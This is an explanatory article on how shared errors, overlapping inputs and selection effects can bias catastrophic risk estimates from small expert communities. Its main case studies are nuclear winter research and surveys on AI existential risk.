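# Detecting Systematic Bias in Catastrophic Risk Assessments from Small Expert Communities

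## Systematic bias in forecasts of catastrophe, and why outcomes rarely correct it

A catastrophic risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a very large disaster is, or of how much harm it would do. For common hazards, analysts can base the estimate on how often the event has happened. Insurers, for example, know roughly how often a river floods from records of past floods. No such record exists for a nuclear war that darkens the sky, a pandemic started by an engineered pathogen or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Analysts compute these risks from a chain of assumptions, equations or simulations, and the result is called a model-based assessment.

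A small expert community is the few people who produce most of the estimates of a given risk and review one another's work. Researchers who study nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war, are one example. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, counted eleven comprehensive studies from the last decade of the Cold War, by more than twenty-five researchers in four countries. The field has grown only a little since. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), the notice for a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, contrasts the thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs with only tens on the human future after a nuclear conflict.

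Many small sciences are sound, but experts who share data, models, teachers and sometimes aims can all be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, even though much of it comes from what they share.

### Shared error and own error

Random error differs from one estimate to the next. One analyst guesses a little high, another a little low, and averaging shrinks the difference. Systematic bias pushes many estimates in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. A simple model separates the two. Write each expert's estimate as

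estimate = truth + b + e

where b is the bias that all the experts share and e is the expert's own error, which averages zero across experts and has standard deviation σ. The average of n independent estimates misses the truth by b plus the average of the n own errors. Square that miss and take its expected value. The cross term vanishes because the own errors average zero, and the average of n own errors has variance σ²/n, which leaves

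mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Adding experts reduces only the second term. With b = 1 and σ = 1, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is as follows.

| Number of estimates averaged | Typical error, b = 1 | Typical error, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Increasing the number of estimates from one to twenty-five cuts the typical error only from 1.41 to 1.02. Without the shared bias, the same increase would have cut the error by four fifths.

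The right-hand column is also roughly the margin of error that an outsider would calculate from the experts' disagreement, which depends on σ but not on b. Suppose the unit is a factor of ten and the true probability of some disaster is 1 in 1,000. Experts with b = 1 scatter around 1 in 100. The average of twenty-five such experts would be near 1 in 100, with an apparent margin, at two standard errors, of about 1 in 250 to 1 in 40, which is far from the true value. If b were −1, the average would be near 1 in 10,000, with an equally narrow margin.

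Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same result for hiring panels, grant committees and juries of language models. Averaging twelve judges brings their random error down to 0.29 of one judge's, while whatever bias they all hold passes through untouched, so the panel gains confidence much faster than accuracy. (If the own errors are correlated as well, even the second term stops shrinking.)

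A biased group is still usually a better source than one of its members. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared the expected squared error of a crowd's average with that of a randomly drawn member, and found that the crowd's error was almost always lower, even when its members were biased. The paper also re-analysed an experiment in which the information given to sports bettors had made their predictions worse. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than its individual members. The formula also favours the group, with an error of 1.02 compared with 1.41 for a single expert. A biased community may well be the best source available, but its estimate can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

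Climate models provide a measured example of how large b can be. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues compared present-day surface temperatures simulated by twenty-three models from sixteen institutions with observations. They then averaged larger and larger subsets of the models and tracked the typical local error of the average. Most of the improvement came with the first five models, and after ten the error barely fell. With twenty-two models, it was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent, and about half of a single model's typical error would have remained even with infinitely many models of the same quality. In the formula, a floor of one half corresponds to a b slightly below 0.6σ, so a shared error can dominate the average even when it is a good deal smaller than the individual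 errors.

Statisticians who combine climate models often leave b out of the equation. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes this "truth plus error" approach, which assumes that each model's error is unique to that model, so adding models always improves the estimate. The same paper warns that models based on the same limited knowledge will inevitably share some limitations.

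Knutti and colleagues could detect the error floor because they could compare the models with measured temperatures. They point out that nobody can make that comparison for the future climate. The problem is worse for the catastrophes considered here, as nuclear winter shows.

### Nuclear winter in outline

The nuclear winter hypothesis, which dates from the early 1980s, holds that nuclear detonations over or near cities start fires that produce smoke containing black soot. The heat of the fires carries some of the soot upwards, and sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them further. Rain washes out most of the soot that stays low, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. There it spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight, so the surface cools, rainfall declines and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The size of the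 climate effect depends on the soot injection, the mass of soot from burning cities that reaches the stratosphere, measured in teragrams (Tg, million tonnes). Studies commonly use 5 Tg for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States and Russia, and simulations of the larger figure have produced global cooling of seven to eight degrees Celsius. According to the historian Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly concluded that severe cooling is likely, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Both groups largely accept that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there, and rival simulations of the same war give very different answers. A United Nations scientific panel, whose study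 Ross expects in 2027, was still working on the question when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared in November.

### Why events do not settle the matter

A weather forecaster who overstates the chance of rain can discover the bias within a season, but discovering the same bias in forecasts of a rare catastrophe can take centuries. Suppose a community puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1 in 100 when the truth is 1 in 1,000. Thirty years without a disaster have a probability of 74% under the first figure and 97% under the second, so they favour the correct figure by only 1.3 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a disaster. If the community's estimate is too low instead, outcomes can correct it only when the disaster happens.

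Assessments of nuclear winter concern what would follow a nuclear war, so a year without one provides no evidence about the smoke it would produce. Scouras and colleagues observe that nobody can test the full sequence of events directly.

Partial tests exist, but each covers a single link in the chain, often under conditions unlike those being forecast. Observers have watched smoke from forest fires rise to great heights, and Hiroshima provides a record of how much of one city burned after one bomb. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, cautions that past urban fires may be poor guides because building materials, city layouts and fire standards have changed. Other links have no data for comparison; according to CISAC, there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings. The review adds that uncertainty accumulates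 from each step to the next, so a good result on one link is little evidence that the final forecast is right.

That leaves peer review, which in a larger field would catch many mistakes before events exposed them. Scouras and colleagues, three physicists with doctorates, write that they struggled to work out the state of the science. Papers describe their models incompletely, and key assumptions about the amount of fuel or the height of the smoke sometimes appear in earlier studies. They worry that the only competent referees may come from the same small pool as the authors. They give no figures on who reviewed what, so this is a concern rather than a finding, but the reasoning is strong, because a referee who has used the same burned area in their own paper is unlikely to query it.

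### How a shared error gets in

Bias most often spreads when studies reuse earlier inputs. One team makes a reasonable guess, later teams cite it, and after a few rounds it looks like an established value. Scouras and colleagues found three studies that assumed each detonation would burn thirteen square kilometres because that is the area that burned at Hiroshima. That figure is too high if modern concrete cities burn less readily, or too low if their fuel carries fire further. Studies also inherit errors from earlier results. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) bases its estimates of skin-cancer deaths on earlier simulations of 5 Tg and 150 Tg, so any errors in those simulations carry over to its estimates.

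Teams that choose their own numbers can still share a model structure that leaves out the same processes. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argue that this most likely makes the spread among climate models understate the real uncertainty, since modelling groups have exchanged methods and results for years. The National Academies committee notes that nuclear winter research relies on a single Earth system model for its predictions about the oceans. The direction of the error depends on what is missing. A model with too little rain in the smoke plume leaves too much soot in the air, while one that omits the feedback from snow and ice ends the cold too early.

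Bias can also come from who enters a field and what they stand to gain. People who already think a danger is grave have more reason to spend a career on it, which pushes the field's estimates up. Self-selection also pushes down the estimates of those who build a technology, since people who think it manageable have more reason to build it. Advocacy and institutional interest work in both directions too. Scouras and colleagues judge that positions on nuclear winter correlate highly with positions on nuclear weapons, both among those who want smaller arsenals and among those who want a strong deterrent. Ross puts more weight on the interests of the weapons laboratories, which gain from an assertive nuclear posture. That is a fair point about incentives, but it cannot show that a particular smoke calculation is wrong.

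Caution can bias an estimate as well. An analyst who wants to be safe takes the worst plausible value at each step, and the final figure is far worse than any single choice would suggest. Some studies of nuclear war assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, but the National Academies committee thinks about half is more likely. Assuming full use raises the estimate, whatever the motive. Scientific caution often lowers an estimate, when an analyst leaves out every harm that lacks firm evidence and so counts it as zero.

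The last source of bias is reluctance to sound alarmist. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller called Carl Sagan, the best-known proponent of nuclear winter, a propagandist, and a younger scientist watching could easily have concluded that moderate estimates were safer for a career. Ross argues that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones, whatever the observations show, is a form of partiality, and attributes this preference to a Los Alamos scientist who had urged colleagues to be "very even handed". The quoted words don't express that preference. Ross's general point still holds, because a habit of shading estimates towards the middle produces a shared error just as a habit of exaggeration does, and outsiders will find it harder to notice.

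Several of these sources of bias can operate at once and partly cancel out. Finding one therefore shows how b could differ from zero, but not by how much and often not in which direction. The same questions apply to a community's critics, who also have training, employers and estimates inherited from earlier work.

### The order of the checks

The checks start with the people and the papers, then turn to the model, and then use evidence from outside the community. If any of them finds a sign of bias, the estimate deserves less confidence than the experts' agreement suggests, but that does not mean the danger is small.

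| Check | Positive finding | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Count the independent opinions | Many estimates go back to a few sources | Agreement carries less weight, though the number may still be right |
| Ask who joins the field and what they stand to gain | Members differ from outsiders in prior belief or interest | A lean in that direction is more likely, but its size remains unknown |
| Record which way each assumption leans | Most of the doubtful choices push the same way | The sign of the bias is probably known |
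| Vary the inputs and the structure | A few assumptions drive the result | A bias in those few matters, and most others can wait |
| Rebuild the estimate with rival models | The answer changes with the form of the model | The community's stated range is too narrow |
| Test the experts on known outcomes and against outside forecasters | Experts miss repeatedly in one direction, or outsiders disagree with them | A repeated miss is evidence of bias, while disagreement alone leaves open who is wrong |
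| Commission an independent review | Outsiders find errors that the community's referees passed | Other results that went through the same referees need a second look |

Only after these does it make sense to correct the estimate itself, by moving the central figure, widening the range around it, or both.

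## Counting how many independent opinions there are

The assessor first lists every published estimate of the risk, including those by critics and those that found almost no effect. For each estimate, the assessor records the authors, who trained them, who funded the work, the model or computer code, and the source of the input figures. Tracing the inputs takes the most work, because the assessor has to follow each key number back to the paper in which someone first measured, calculated or guessed it. Two estimates that lead back to the same paper share any error in it, even if their authors have never met.

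### The effective number of experts

The list shows where estimates overlap, but not how much information the overlap costs. For that the assessor needs the effective number of experts, which is how many fully independent experts would carry the same information as the actual group. Suppose n experts have errors of equal variance v, and the average correlation between two experts' errors is ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones). The variance of the sum of their errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of average size ρv. Dividing by n² gives

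variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent experts has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten experts at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of experts can count as more than two.

| Average correlation ρ | 5 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit |
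|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The formula also applies to the climate models that Knutti and colleagues compared with observations. Averaging the models could not remove half of a typical error. That half accounts for a quarter of the squared error, so ρ is about 0.25, and any number of such models would count as at most four independent ones. Their twenty-two models count as 3.5.

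The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) credits Clemen and Winkler with an algebraic formula for what a correlated expert adds to a group. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that survey statisticians already had the expression above from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on samples whose members resemble one another. The expression also follows from the algebra in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) when the experts state probabilities and are equally correlated.

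The formula describes a plain average. When the correlation is concentrated in one part of the group, averaging that part first recovers some of the lost information. Suppose eight of ten experts work in one laboratory and have errors correlated at 0.8, while the other two are independent of everyone. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.5, so a plain average of the ten counts as 1.8 independent experts. Averaging the eight first, and then averaging the result with the two outsiders' figures, counts as 3.2. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives the general rule that the best combination of independent clusters is a weighted average of the cluster averages. To do this, an assessor needs a list of who belongs to which cluster.

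Correlation also makes unanimity much weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels whose members are each right 70% of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in 20 million. At a correlation of 0.2, all fourteen were wrong on one question in 2,000, and at 0.5, on one in 66.

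### Measuring the correlation, or bounding it

Because ρ is a correlation between errors, measuring it requires questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used such questions from 28 expert panels run by Delft University of Technology. They marked each expert's central guess as too high or too low and correlated the marks across questions. Eight experts on how accidental releases disperse answered 23 questions and had an average correlation of 0.55, so they count as 1.6 independent experts. Five property investment managers had an average correlation of 0.32 and count as 2.2, more than the larger panel.

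In the dispersion panel, all eight guesses fell on the same side of the truth on ten of the 23 questions. If the experts had kept their individual tendencies to guess high or low but erred independently, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the other panels, which they thought might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the panels that seemed independent tended to have few test questions, so dependence in some of them may have gone undetected.

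The method can miss a constant error in one direction, which is the purest form of the bias b. If every expert guesses too low on every question, the marks never vary and no correlation can be calculated. Even when one can be calculated, it can look harmless despite such an error.

Language models can answer far more test questions than people will. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about a thousand items with known labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine count as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

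For a catastrophe there are no known outcomes, and the experts' disagreement does not reveal a shared error. The assessor can still set a lower bound on ρ from the map of inputs. Suppose several teams use the same soot figure but separate climate models, and the two sources of error add up (on a logarithmic scale, if the steps multiply). With variance S from the soot figure and variance C from each climate model, the correlation between two teams' errors is

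ρ = S / (S + C)

If the soot figure and the climate model contribute equally to the error, ρ is 0.5 and the teams can never count as more than two independent opinions. If the typical error from the soot figure is twice that from the climate model, ρ is 0.8 and the limit falls to 1.25. The true correlation will be higher still if the climate models also share errors. S and C are judgements, so it is better to give a range for the effective number than a single figure.

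### Who wrote the nuclear winter papers

The Johns Hopkins review names the studies behind its counts in its notes and appendix, so an outsider can rebuild the list. Scouras and colleagues found that publications peaked soon after the first major paper in 1983, fell to one or two a year from 1987 and practically stopped between 1994 and 2006. The revival since 2007 has depended heavily on three scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon and Alan Robock. Turco and Toon co-wrote the 1983 paper, and Robock published his first study a year later.

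The review's notes cite twelve modelling studies from the Cold War, including the 1983 paper, and four of them have at least one of the three as an author. Its appendix lists nine from 2007 to 2020, and five of those do. Adding a 2019 study that the review discusses but leaves out of the appendix makes it six of ten. The share has therefore grown from a third to more than half. Some lines of research that were separate in the 1980s have also merged. For example, Georgiy Stenchikov, who co-wrote the 1984 Soviet study, was one of Robock's co-authors in 2007.

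Papers on the consequences of nuclear winter make the literature look larger than it is. Scouras and colleagues name seven, on subjects such as oceans, fisheries, famine and the economy, that came from one grant to Robock and Toon. An assessor counting independent opinions on how much soot a war would produce should leave such papers out.

Studies with different authors can still share inputs. None of the three is an author of a 2013 study led by A. Stenke. But according to the review, like Toon's 2007 and 2019 papers, it assumed that each bomb would burn thirteen square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel in a city from its population density.

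*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* took its 150 Tg figure for a war between the United States and Russia from simulations published in 2021. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, call 150 Tg the standard scenario and cite the 2021 paper along with others from 2019 and 2007. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Winter* (2022), a blog post critical of the field, traces the 2007 figure to the midpoint of a set of estimates from 1990. This is consistent with a 1990 appraisal by Turco, Toon and others, which considered a range of 20 to 290 Tg. Four papers published over nineteen years therefore appear to rest on a single range, and using only the midpoint hides the fact that the highest estimate was more than fourteen times the lowest.

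The blog Naval Gazing notes that all the papers cited in the article it set out to rebut had Turco, Toon or Robock as an author, and adds that the few papers by others tend to find notably smaller effects. The second claim is weak, because Scouras and colleagues judge most of the India–Pakistan studies since 2007 to be consistent with the Toon and Robock results, with the Los Alamos simulations as the exception. The blog's own estimate of how much soot reaches the stratosphere relies partly on two papers by that Los Alamos team, and those two papers should count as one source.

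### New studies with old soot figures

In 2026 two groups outside the circle of Turco, Toon and Robock reported new simulations. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) used an Earth system model to simulate a war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. None of these University of Exeter researchers appears on the Johns Hopkins list. In the first year the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average, Russia by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C, and rain and snowfall decreased by about 40% across mid-latitude croplands. The effects on the climate lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, which identifies the model as the UK Earth System Model. Around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually came down in the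 Southern Hemisphere.

These results confirm that a British model also produces years of cooling when it starts with 5 Tg of soot, but they are not new evidence that a war would produce that much. The preprint's abstract gives 5 Tg as the simulation's starting point, and the supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* then argues that the figure is plausible. It multiplies about 30 million people by 11 ± 4 tonnes of fuel each, and assumes that 70% of the people live in towns, 4% of the burned fuel becomes soot and a fifth of the soot is lost near the fires. The result is 4.7 to 10 Tg if all the urban fuel burns, and 1.4 to 7.1 Tg if the detonations ignite 30% to 70% of it. The fuel per person and the loss near the fires both come from Toon's 2007 paper, so the estimate is not an independent check on that paper.

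The check is also loose. A hundred bombs that each burned the area of Hiroshima would burn 1,300 square kilometres, about 0.2% of the region. For that area to contain 30% of the urban fuel, it would need nearly 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a hundred times the regional average. This is possible if the bombs fall on the densest parts of cities. However, the same supplement's estimate of local fallout assumes that the hundred detonations are spaced evenly across the region, and fires spaced that way would produce far less than 5 Tg. The Exeter team acknowledges that the uncertainties are large.

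Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, compared a war between India and Pakistan that releases 5 Tg of soot with one between the United States and Russia that releases 16 Tg. The smaller war destroyed about 12% of the world's ozone, roughly as much as the larger one, which Zhuo attributes to stronger upward transport in the tropics. Here too, the soot figures came from previous studies, according to Le Page (2026) in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. The team is also not entirely new to the subject, since Francesco Pausata led one of the nine studies on the Johns Hopkins list.

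### Families of climate models

A study that runs a new climate model on an old soot estimate is independent only in its climate modelling, and even that may be only partly independent. Modelling groups build each version on the last and borrow components from one another, so they can inherit mistakes in the code. Jewson and Hawkins made the general point about models that exchange methods and results, and the nuclear winter studies contain several examples. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) used the American Community Earth System Model (CESM) with an atmospheric component called WACCM. The Los Alamos team used CESM for its rival estimate, and Zhuo's team used a later version. Pausata's 2016 study used a Norwegian model built on code from the American centre that develops CESM.

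| Study | Link to earlier authors | Soot injection | Climate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues | Toon and Robock are authors | 5 Tg | CESM, version 1 |
| Ranjithkumar and colleagues | None on the Johns Hopkins list | 5 Tg, assumed | UK Earth System Model |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Pausata | 5 and 16 Tg, from earlier studies | CESM, version 2 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Pausata | 12 to 24 Tg, chosen as a range | Canadian Earth System Model |
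| *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* | Robock is an author | 5 and 150 Tg, from earlier simulations | CESM, version 1 (existing runs) |

The Canadian model is the most interesting entry because its developers worked independently of the other groups and its results differ. In the simulations by Cheung and colleagues, more than two thirds of the soot left the atmosphere within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. If the Canadian result is right, studies with related models have shared an error that makes simulated nuclear winters last too long. But the Canadian result may well be wrong, since the model represents the stratosphere coarsely and does not simulate soot particles sticking together. The amounts and locations of the soot also differed from those in earlier studies. In his signed referee report on *Unexpected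 land-surface warming*, Robock noted that soot had lasted much longer in previous work and asked the team to explain why. The Canadian model also shares its ocean component, NEMO, with the UK Earth System Model, so it is related to at least one of the others.

### A consensus among 241 language models

A much larger group can contain even less independent information. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question came from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 0% and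 70%.

Treating the models' answers as independent gives a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points around their mean, a precision few people would defend. If the models' errors on this question were as correlated as those of the nine judges, the 241 models would be equivalent to about two and a half independent ones. That correlation comes from a different task, so it is only a rough guide, but even a correlation one-tenth as large would leave the equivalent of fewer than 25 independent models.

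Kauk concludes that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. References to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Newer models' answers were also closer together than those of older models, as would be expected if the newer ones shared more training data. The answers were not simply copied from the researchers' survey, whose median was half as high. More expensive models also gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and Kauk leaves open the possibility that the more capable ones have some information about their own abilities. Training a model without the published estimates and asking it the same question would help to settle this. Until someone does, the 241 answers add very little to the human estimates that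 they probably reflect.

### How the count misleads

Shared authors are easy to count, but the formula requires an estimate of shared errors. In 2019 Robock's group used a different climate model to repeat its earlier simulation of a large war, and got consistent results. On the climate link, those two simulations are more independent of each other than the Mills and Los Alamos studies, which have no author in common but used the same model. Counting shared authors alone would make the Mills and Los Alamos studies look like the more independent pair.

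Researchers sometimes share an input on purpose. In his referee report, Robock also asked why the Canadian simulations had not used the soot amounts from Toon's 2019 paper, which would have let readers compare the results. The request was reasonable, because two climate models can only be compared properly if they start with the same soot. The results then show what would happen if a war produced that much soot. They are misleading only when someone cites them as separate evidence that a war would produce that much.

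Agreement is hardest to interpret when it comes from good evidence. Astronomers give nearly identical times for the next eclipse because they all know the orbits well, but an assessor who looked only at their answers would conclude that they were copying one another. The correlation in the formula is between the experts' errors, which nobody can calculate for a catastrophe because the true value is unknown. The map of inputs helps because agreement based on a careful measurement deserves more trust than agreement based on a guess.

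Experts' errors can be highly correlated and still be small. Ten doctors who read the same sharp X-ray will make few mistakes, though they will tend to make the same ones. Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between how dependent the experts in a panel were and how well calibrated they were, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched what turned out to be true.

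## Checking who joins the field and what they stand to gain

Counting independent opinions shows how weak the evidence from a group's agreement may be, but not whether a shared error would make the estimate too high or too low. The assessor looks for a first clue to the direction in who chose to study the risk, who answered the survey, and who gains from a high or low estimate.

### How worried people end up in the sample

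A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who join a field or answer a survey differ from those who do not. For example, if 100 of 1,000 scientists qualified to study some danger put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, their average is 2.9%. If the more worried scientists are ten times as likely as the others to make the danger their career, they will be just over half of the new field, and the field's average will be 11%. That is nearly four times the average of the profession it came from, even though nobody has been dishonest, changed their mind or miscalculated.

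The same selection effect lowers the average risk estimate among people who build the technology. If the worried scientists are only a tenth as likely as the others to take such a job, the builders' average will be 1.2%.

Neither figure is necessarily wrong. The hundred may be worried because they have read more and know something the wider profession does not. It helps to ask when people formed their view, because concern that came from doing the research is better evidence of danger than concern that led someone to take it up.

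The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest about threats to human survival, collected some data on this. They looked for experts through organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, company laboratories, blogs and Twitter, and chose 80 from several hundred applicants. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risks as one of its main causes. Among the superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts, the share was 9%. The report also found that 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk.

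The experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, and the difference in membership could explain a limited part of that. Suppose that attendees have the same average forecast in both groups, and that non-attendees do too. If attendees average 6% and everyone else 1%, the experts' mean is 3.1% and the superforecasters' is 1.5%, a ratio of about two. The ratio is largest when all non-attendees forecast zero, when it equals the ratio of attendance rates, 42/9, or about 4.7. Medians can differ by more. Attendance may also result from taking the risk seriously, in which case it doesn't explain the experts' higher forecasts.

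A larger and more recent panel had a similar problem with recruitment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For 18 of the risks, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no further safeguards.

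The team invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and opened a public form for experts to nominate themselves. It could track only the database invitations and the nominations by colleagues, which covered 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About 109 more panellists came through the other routes, for which no response rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

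Saeri and colleagues caution that experts who nominate themselves for such surveys may be systematically more concerned about AI than experts in general. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the paper adds that panellists rated only the risks in their own areas, where their concern may be greatest. Selection could therefore have raised the figures both when people joined the panel and when they picked their topics.

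The study measures neither effect, but the team could estimate the first by comparing the people it invited with those who nominated themselves. Some of the high figures may be due to the definition of catastrophe rather than to selection. A loss of more than $100 billion qualified, and that is far more likely than the million deaths that the same category also covered.

### What the people who did not answer could change

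When the response rate is known, simple arithmetic limits the damage that non-response can do. If a share r of the people invited reply, then

mean of everyone invited = r × (mean of those who replied) + (1 − r) × (mean of those who did not)

A 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%. Suppose the respondents to such a survey give an average probability of 10%, and the nonrespondents would have given 2%. The mean for everyone invited is then 0.17 × 10% + 0.83 × 2%, or 3.4%, about a third of the published figure. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have said, so it is best to try several values for their average.

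| Mean that non-respondents would have given | Mean of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 18.3% |

Even if every non-respondent thought the danger was zero, the mean would still be 1.7%. Non-response can therefore exaggerate a mean by a factor of at most 1/r, where r is the response rate. That factor is about six here and five for the people whom Saeri's team could track. A low response rate alone is therefore not enough to dismiss a 10% estimate as negligible. The bound doesn't apply to a median, which would fall to zero if more than half of the people invited thought the danger was zero. It also doesn't account for any bias in the choice of whom to invite.

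Knowing each group's response rate allows a further correction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and included "existential catastrophe" among the possible answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
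|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

The overall mean was 18%, but the two groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences those two groups attended, so their members knew who was asking. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, rather than the number who replied, lowers the mean to about 12%.

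That correction assumes that non-respondents in each group thought like respondents, but at least one did not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known sceptic about AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom therefore drew a random sample of 28 non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did.

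On average, the two highly cited authors among them expected the chance of machines of this ability to reach 50% 47 years earlier than their group's mean. But individual answers in that group had a standard deviation of 110 years, so the average of two replies has a standard error of 78 years, and a 47-year difference could easily be due to chance. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. They reported the comparison only for dates, so non-respondents may still have been less worried about the outcome.

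The method is still the right one. Survey statisticians have used it since the 1940s. They draw a random sample of non-respondents, follow up with them until nearly all have answered, and put the mean of their answers into the formula above. This works only if the follow-up succeeds. Three replies from 28 people is a response rate of 11%, lower than in the original survey, and those three were again self-selected. An assessor with a small budget would do better to choose twenty non-respondents and ask each one question by telephone.

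### Interests on both sides of nuclear winter

People who study a risk for years usually have a stake in the answer. This is unusually clear in nuclear winter research, because the size of the climate effect bears on whether nuclear weapons are usable at all. Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that the smoke from a successful American attack on Soviet cities could endanger the United States even if the Soviet Union hardly retaliated. Later researchers have called this "self-assured destruction". If Sagan was right, a first strike makes little sense, so scientists who hope to discourage nuclear war have a reason to want the effect to be large.

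The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have the opposite interest. Ross argues that many of the Livermore scientists who attacked the hypothesis in the 1980s stood to gain from higher spending on weapons research, and that the hypothesis's implications could have disrupted the Reagan administration's military build-up.

Each side has accused the other of letting these interests affect its science. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that nuclear winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He argued that the researchers had chosen unrealistic amounts of fuel and relied on crude climate models, and that other models suggested rain would remove much of the smoke. Anyone can check those three criticisms without knowing the researchers' motives, so the criticisms are more useful than the remark about integrity.

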